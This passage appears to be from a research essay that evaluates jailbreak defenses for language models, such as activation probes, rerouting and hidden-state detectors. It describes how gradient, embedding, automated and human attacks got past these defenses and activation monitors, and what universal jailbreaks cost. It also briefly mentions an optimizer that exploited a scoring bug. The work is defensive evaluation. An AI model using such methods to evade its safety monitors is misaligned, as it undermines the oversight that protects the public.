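On Vicuna-7B, the first four detectors caught almost none of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues calculated the shares of attacks that both succeeded and escaped detection by multiplying the jailbreak rate by the rate of missed detections. This is exact only if successful and failed jailbreaks are equally easy to detect, but the assumption makes almost no difference on Vicuna-7B because so few attacks were detected.

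Their explanation is that each of these detectors checks a limited set of features, which leaves the attacker free to vary many others. SaP, for example, requires the state to satisfy a list of inequalities, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, many states satisfy them all and still lead to a harmful answer. The 2017 image detector that read one early layer probably had the same weakness.

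MTK did much better, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. It compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless, and sorts the reference prompts by their distance from it at every layer. It then records how high the nearest harmless prompts rank and looks for unusual sequences of ranks. If the closest harmless prompt is third overall, a small change in the model's state leaves it third, and its rank changes only when two reference prompts swap places. The rank is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, like the rounded pixel value in the one-pixel classifier.

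MTK's use of ranks shatters the gradients an attacker would follow. Zhang and colleagues rightly attacked it using a smooth approximation of the ranks, but they also present the difficulty of optimizing against ranks as an advantage. Athalye and colleagues gave readers reason to doubt defenses with that property. MTK may be more robust than the other defenses, or the approximation may have been poor. An attack that needs no gradients, like the one that broke rerouting, would be a more informative test.

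### A system that withstood human testers

The best evidence for a defense that withstood attack comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a linear probe reads the activations at all layers while the model answers. The system flags about 5.5 percent of traffic as suspicious and sends it to a second classifier, a separate language model that reads the text of the exchange. The final score weights the probe slightly more than the second classifier.

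Human testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to find a single strategy that would get this system to answer eight forbidden questions in detail about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, a strategy that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight. The system achieved this while refusing only 0.05 percent of requests in normal use.

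This is a much more demanding test than a list of old jailbreaks, because testers could change their approach after each failure. However, the apparent improvement over earlier systems could be due to chance. At the rate for Anthropic's older safeguard, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would still have about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none.

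It is also unclear how much of the robustness came from the probe. The probe alone was evaluated in a static test, on about 7,000 exchanges that testers had produced earlier, and attacks succeeded about 1.4 percent of the time. Nobody reported an attack designed to evade the probe. Combining the probe with the second classifier worked better than using either alone because they made fairly different mistakes.

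Human testers may also miss attacks that automated tools can find. Experts outside the bounty program had used such tools to find universal jailbreaks for the preceding system, which had no probe. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers 92 to 100 percent of the time, though it is unclear whether those classifiers included the probe.

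### Why gradients are a poor guide through text

Most early tests of these defenses relied partly on gradient searches over text. Nasr and colleagues consider such searches still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with the text. The problem exists even when a model has no defense and its gradients are perfectly accurate.

Suppose an attacker can change one token, the model represents each token by a single number e, and the attacker wants to make the loss (e − 1)² as small as possible. The current token is at e = 0, and the only alternative is at e = 3. At 0 the loss is 1 and its slope is −2, which correctly shows that e should increase. An attacker who controls the embeddings can move to e = 1 and bring the loss to zero. An attacker who needs a real token has to jump to 3. The slope predicts a loss of

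1 − 2·3 = −5,

but the actual loss there is (3 − 1)² = 4, so the change makes things worse.

The gradient in this example is unmasked and accurate close to the current token, but the replacement token is too far away for it to be reliable. An attacker can avoid this problem on images by taking small steps, which text doesn't allow. A successful prompt may also differ from the current one in many tokens, and each change may look useless on its own.

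The original rerouting results show the same effect on a model without the defense. GCG, which searches over real tokens, succeeded against the ordinary Llama-3-8B just over half as often as the embedding attack did, even before Schwinn and Geisler improved the embedding attack.

A failed text attack can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found a way to tell the two apart. They first used brute force to find prompts that made a model produce rare but harmless text. Then they tested whether existing attacks could find such a prompt in the same search space. Because a solution existed, any failure was due to the attack. The attacks did badly, which showed that their limited success against chat models was no evidence of robustness.

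This complicates the comparison with 2018. A gradient attack on an ordinary image classifier almost always succeeds, so when one failed against a defense, the defense had either removed the adversarial examples or disturbed the gradient. Athalye and colleagues could look for the disturbance and repair it. A gradient attack on text can fail even when the defense hasn't disturbed the gradient. There may then be nothing to repair, and the defense can look strong without showing any of the warning signs that depend on broken gradients.

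### Masking, weak attacks and unfamiliar inputs

A defense can do misleadingly well in its first test because it masks gradients, because the attack was weak, or because both the training and the test left out a kind of input that attackers later used. These explanations can overlap, and the evidence for each differs from case to case.

| Case | Masked gradients? | Weak first attack? | Input outside the training data? |
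|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting, embedding attack | No serious masking | Yes | Probably also, since the vectors match no words |
| Rerouting, fluent white-box attack | No sign of it | Yes | Unknown |
| Rerouting, human testers | Not relevant, as people use no gradients | Yes | Yes, for long conversations |
| Rerouting, reinforcement learning | Not relevant to this attack | Yes | Unknown |
| JBShield | No | Yes | Not the main cause |
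| HiddenDetect, SaP, HSF, GradSafe | No sign of it | Yes | Not the main cause |
| MTK | Likely, because of the ranks | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The gradients in the embedding attack on rerouting must have been useful, because the improved attack followed them to 100 percent success. Rerouting often makes internal vectors much longer, which may have disrupted the original attack if it was sensitive to step size. That problem would be similar to, but milder than, the scaling problem in defensive distillation. But the original attack was also too weak against ordinary models, so its poor design is the simpler explanation.

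Long conversations are the clearest case of missing training data. Lu and colleagues made multi-turn attacks less successful by adding training examples, which should not have helped if masking had caused the failure. The reinforcement-learning attack is harder to diagnose because Nasr and colleagues did not examine the internal states that their prompts produced. The successful prompts may have produced states unlike those in the training set, or familiar states that the training had failed to disable.

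JBShield and the four other detectors failed for a different reason. The attacker could use their gradients to target the features that each detector reads, leaving the rest of the model's internal state free to carry the harmful request. The recalibrations of JBShield suggest that more examples of the same kind would probably not fix this. The failures closely repeat those of the image detectors of 2017, most of which also failed without masking gradients.

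In nearly all these cases, the first tests were weak, so the skeptic's third premise is largely right. But only MTK closely resembles the typical defense of 2018, in which part of the design made the gradient useless. Rerouting is more like the later image defenses whose developers had stopped the attack too early or given it the wrong goal.

When an image classifier masked its gradients, researchers could often determine whether the defense worked by attacking it with a repaired gradient. When testing a language model, they can use an embedding attack to check whether the gradients work, even if no real user could run that attack. If it succeeds while text attacks fail, the defense may score well because text is hard to search, and its score can fall as search methods improve, even if the model doesn't change.

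## Worst-case robustness and the cost of an attack

A defense that only makes attacks harder to find can still be worth having. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, which a computer could try in an instant. It protects a bank card because the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, so a thief has a 0.03 percent chance of guessing it. Defenders of representation-level methods can similarly argue that attackers may be able to break these methods but will rarely find it worth the trouble.

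Whether the PIN is secure depends on the standard. Under a worst-case standard, a defense must stop every attack within the threat model, and the PIN fails. Under a cost standard, a defense only has to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker will spend. The US policy group ARI takes the second view, describing effective security as making attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that adversaries avoid them or fail.

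Research on image classifiers used the worst-case standard almost by default. The limit ε defined an exact set of altered images, so it made sense to ask whether any of them fooled the network. The effort an attack took hardly mattered. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms requiring little compute broke these defenses far more effectively than any person could, which is unusual in computer security. Researchers also attacked their own copies of a network, so they could make as many attempts as they wanted.

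Nasr and colleagues apply the worst-case standard to language models too. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defense worked, not how hard it was to break. They accept that a defense may rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it takes more computation than current technology can deliver. A defense that an attacker can break in 24 hours with a cluster of graphics processors does not qualify. Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so making an attack take 13 times as much computation is like adding fewer than four bits. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

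This is a sensible rule for judging a claim of robustness. A company deciding whether to install a defense also needs to know how many would-be attackers it will stop, how much computing it will use, and how many false alarms it will raise.

### When a low success rate protects

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed over many, as in the earlier example of 392 attempts per request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1 percent, 100 attempts produce at least one success 63 percent of the time. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so if each costs c, the expected cost is c/p. At one cent per attempt, that is one dollar. Cutting the success rate to 0.1 percent raises the expected cost to ten dollars, which would deter few attackers.

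Detection changes the result much more. If the company bans the account after a failed attempt with probability b, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)·b).

With p still at 1 percent, this is 17 percent if b is 5 percent and 2 percent if b is 50 percent. An attacker who can open new accounts can start again, and would need about six accounts on average when b is 5 percent, so the cost of the attack includes the price of those accounts.

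Real attempts are not independent. A 1 percent success rate could also mean that one request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do, in which case repeating a failed request is useless. But attackers learn from their failures. They may also find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Once someone finds one, they can reuse it or publish it, and other people can then use it with almost no effort until the company blocks it.

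### Do representation-level defenses raise the cost?

The most direct figure comes from *Revisiting JBShield*, which reports that attacks on the rebuilt version of JBShield succeeded on 7 percent of requests and took 13 times as much computation as attacks on the original detector. If attacks on the original succeeded on 47 percent of requests, an attacker must now try about 6.7 times as many requests per success, each taking 13 times the computation. Each success therefore takes about 87 times as much computation, assuming that the thirteenfold figure includes failed searches.

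But attackers will choose whichever working attack takes the least effort, and that may not be the one the defender measured. Prompts from PAIR, the older black-box method, often evaded the rebuilt detector too, so the real increase in effort is unknown.

Attackers who evade a defense may also get a worse answer from the model. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that adversarial attacks could evade activation monitors, but that doing so lowered the model's performance on the complex task of writing database code.

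Attacks on text classifiers can have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had defeated Anthropic's older safeguard, which had no probe. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one attack and to 32.3 percent with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that damage the answers less.

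Zhu and colleagues report that this penalty shrinks as models improve. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five biology benchmarks. The most capable model, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, lost very little performance under nearly all of them. The study covers one family of models and uses harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones. It also doesn't separately measure the performance lost by evading a probe, which could be greater because the attacker has to change the same internal states that the model uses to answer. Still, a developer can't rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse to compensate for a weak defense.

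### Google's probes for Gemini

Google and Anthropic both use probes in their products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind Google's. The probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded while it processes a prompt, to check for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because legitimate security work can look very similar.

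The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as a classifier that reads the prompt's text. All three probes were trained only on short prompts. The first two use attention, which lets a probe weight some tokens more than others.

| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | AI-disguised requests missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Harmless coding prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
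| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Standard attention probe | 2.4% | 43.4% | 87.9% | 0.3% |
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 70.5% | 47.6% | 99.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 6.1% | 0.3% |

The selected probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on known jailbreaks. But when another AI model disguised the harmful requests, the probe missed twice as many as Flash. The disguising model didn't revise its prompts after a failure, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

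The results for long prompts are more encouraging. The selected probe scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score, so a long harmless passage can't lower the score of a harmful one. This closed most of the gap without any long training examples, which would have made training 22 times as expensive. Some failures on unfamiliar inputs therefore come from the probe's design and can be fixed without new data.

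The selected probe also costs the defender less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads every prompt. Sending the 8 percent of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error are wide. A probe this cheap can be worth using if it stops careless attackers, even if a skilled attacker can evade it.

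### Anthropic's probe and its human testers

After about 1,736 hours of testing, people had found only one serious weakness in Anthropic's combination of a probe and a second classifier. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. Anthropic reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the first version of its classifiers, which had no probe, for a reward of up to $15,000.

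An unclaimed reward is some evidence that a system is hard to attack, but the other measures of difficulty are weak. The one serious weakness took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum discovery time of any system they tested. But with only one discovery, the minimum is also the average, and the average for the preceding system, which had no probe, was 33 hours. The number of weaknesses found per attempt depends on how testers work. A tester who sends ten small variations on each idea makes a system look ten times as robust as a tester who sends only the best one.

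None of these hours tested the probe separately, and in the static test of the probe alone, nobody was trying to evade it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, still describes probes as harder to fool, on the grounds that an attacker can trick the model's final output more easily than its internal representations. Experiments on image classifiers and on detectors such as HiddenDetect show that attackers with access to the weights can manipulate internal representations too. The claim is more plausible for ordinary users, who can't compute gradients through Claude, but it needs a test in which attackers target the probe.

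### What tests of a closed system can show

A test of a commercial system measures all of its defenses together, including refusal training, classifiers and probes. When an attack fails, an outside tester usually can't tell which defense stopped it. A successful attack is easier to interpret because it shows that the combined defenses were not enough.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a fully automated attack on two such systems. The attacker could see only whether the system blocked a request. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the attack used about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The evaluation scored answers to dangerous biology questions by how much specific technical detail they contained. The attack raised the average score from 0 to 25.5 percent, and basic changes to the prompts raised it to 68 percent. Against OpenAI's input classifier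 for GPT-5, the attack reached 75.6 percent for about $210. The Anthropic system was apparently the earlier one without a probe, so the result is not direct evidence about probes.

The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, but repeated alarms would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned long before the search was complete. So although the classifiers failed the worst-case standard, the companies might still meet the cost standard by noticing hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries. The institute recommends this kind of monitoring, which looks for patterns across many conversations. Account bans can make a weak classifier adequate in practice without making the classifier itself more robust.

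The $330 also doesn't include months of research. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. The effort required deters most people for now, but attackers don't have to repeat the work each time, and anyone who obtains the finished software pays only for the queries.

Automated searches also make many more attempts than human testers do. The human tests of Anthropic's newer system found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. If every attempt had that chance of success, 660,000 attempts would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Automated and human attempts differ too much for this to be a forecast, but it shows that a good result from 198,000 attempts guarantees little against an attacker who can make several times as many.

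### Secrecy and open weights

Carlini could find the faulty line in Sabre because its developers had published their code. Outsiders can't examine the probes in Gemini or Claude in the same way. Anthropic let several outside organizations, including the UK institute and its US counterpart, test versions of its system, but other researchers can't repeat those tests or try the white-box attacks that exposed flaws in most earlier defenses.

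Keeping a probe secret makes an attacker's work harder, and a company could replace a probe that leaks, since retraining one takes little compute. However, a new probe trained on similar data may have similar weaknesses. Similarly, attackers in 2017 could usually evade an image detector by practicing on one they had trained themselves.

If a developer releases the weights, attackers can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, and nobody can ban them. They can also leave out a probe, because it is a separate program. Rerouting stays in the weights, but attackers can search for jailbreaks unobserved or try to undo the training. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's tests, Davies (2025) describes open-weight models as about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute eventually broke every system it tested, so they all failed by the worst-case standard,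 but the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

### Automated testing and the price of a jailbreak

AI systems can now do part of the work of both defense and attack. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, to design better probes. After about 2,500 candidates, it had closed roughly half the gap between a standard attention probe and the best performance they thought possible. They also used it to improve the instructions for disguising harmful requests. In some early runs it found prompts that crashed the test servers, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a successful attack. Automated attacks therefore need the same checks as other attacks.

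Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, used automated tests to put a price on breaking four commercial models. They combined known jailbreak techniques, 1,000 times at random and 500 times with guidance from an expert, and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The estimated price is roughly

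(cost per attempt) × (combinations tried before one works) × (attempts per combination).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated price of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The prices are rough estimates. For Grok 4.5 and chemical weapons, the estimate ranges from $102 to $719, depending on how efficiently the attacker tests each combination. The prices also assume that the attacker already has the testers' software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced the results, explains that the prices measure how hard an attack is to find, not what it would sell for.

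The $14,000 figure is a statistical minimum for this toolkit, and a better attack can cost less. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, such as the one the UK institute used to beat an earlier Anthropic safeguard for about $330.

Timm and colleagues recommend activation monitors as one layer of defense and expect them to be harder to bypass than text filters in many cases. Because their comparison tested complete products, it can't show how much such monitors contributed to the two good results. It does show a limit of judging a single model by the cost of attacking it. An attacker who gives up on Claude Fable 5 can turn to Grok 4.5, so making one company's model expensive to attack prevents little harm if another company's model can give similar help for $58.
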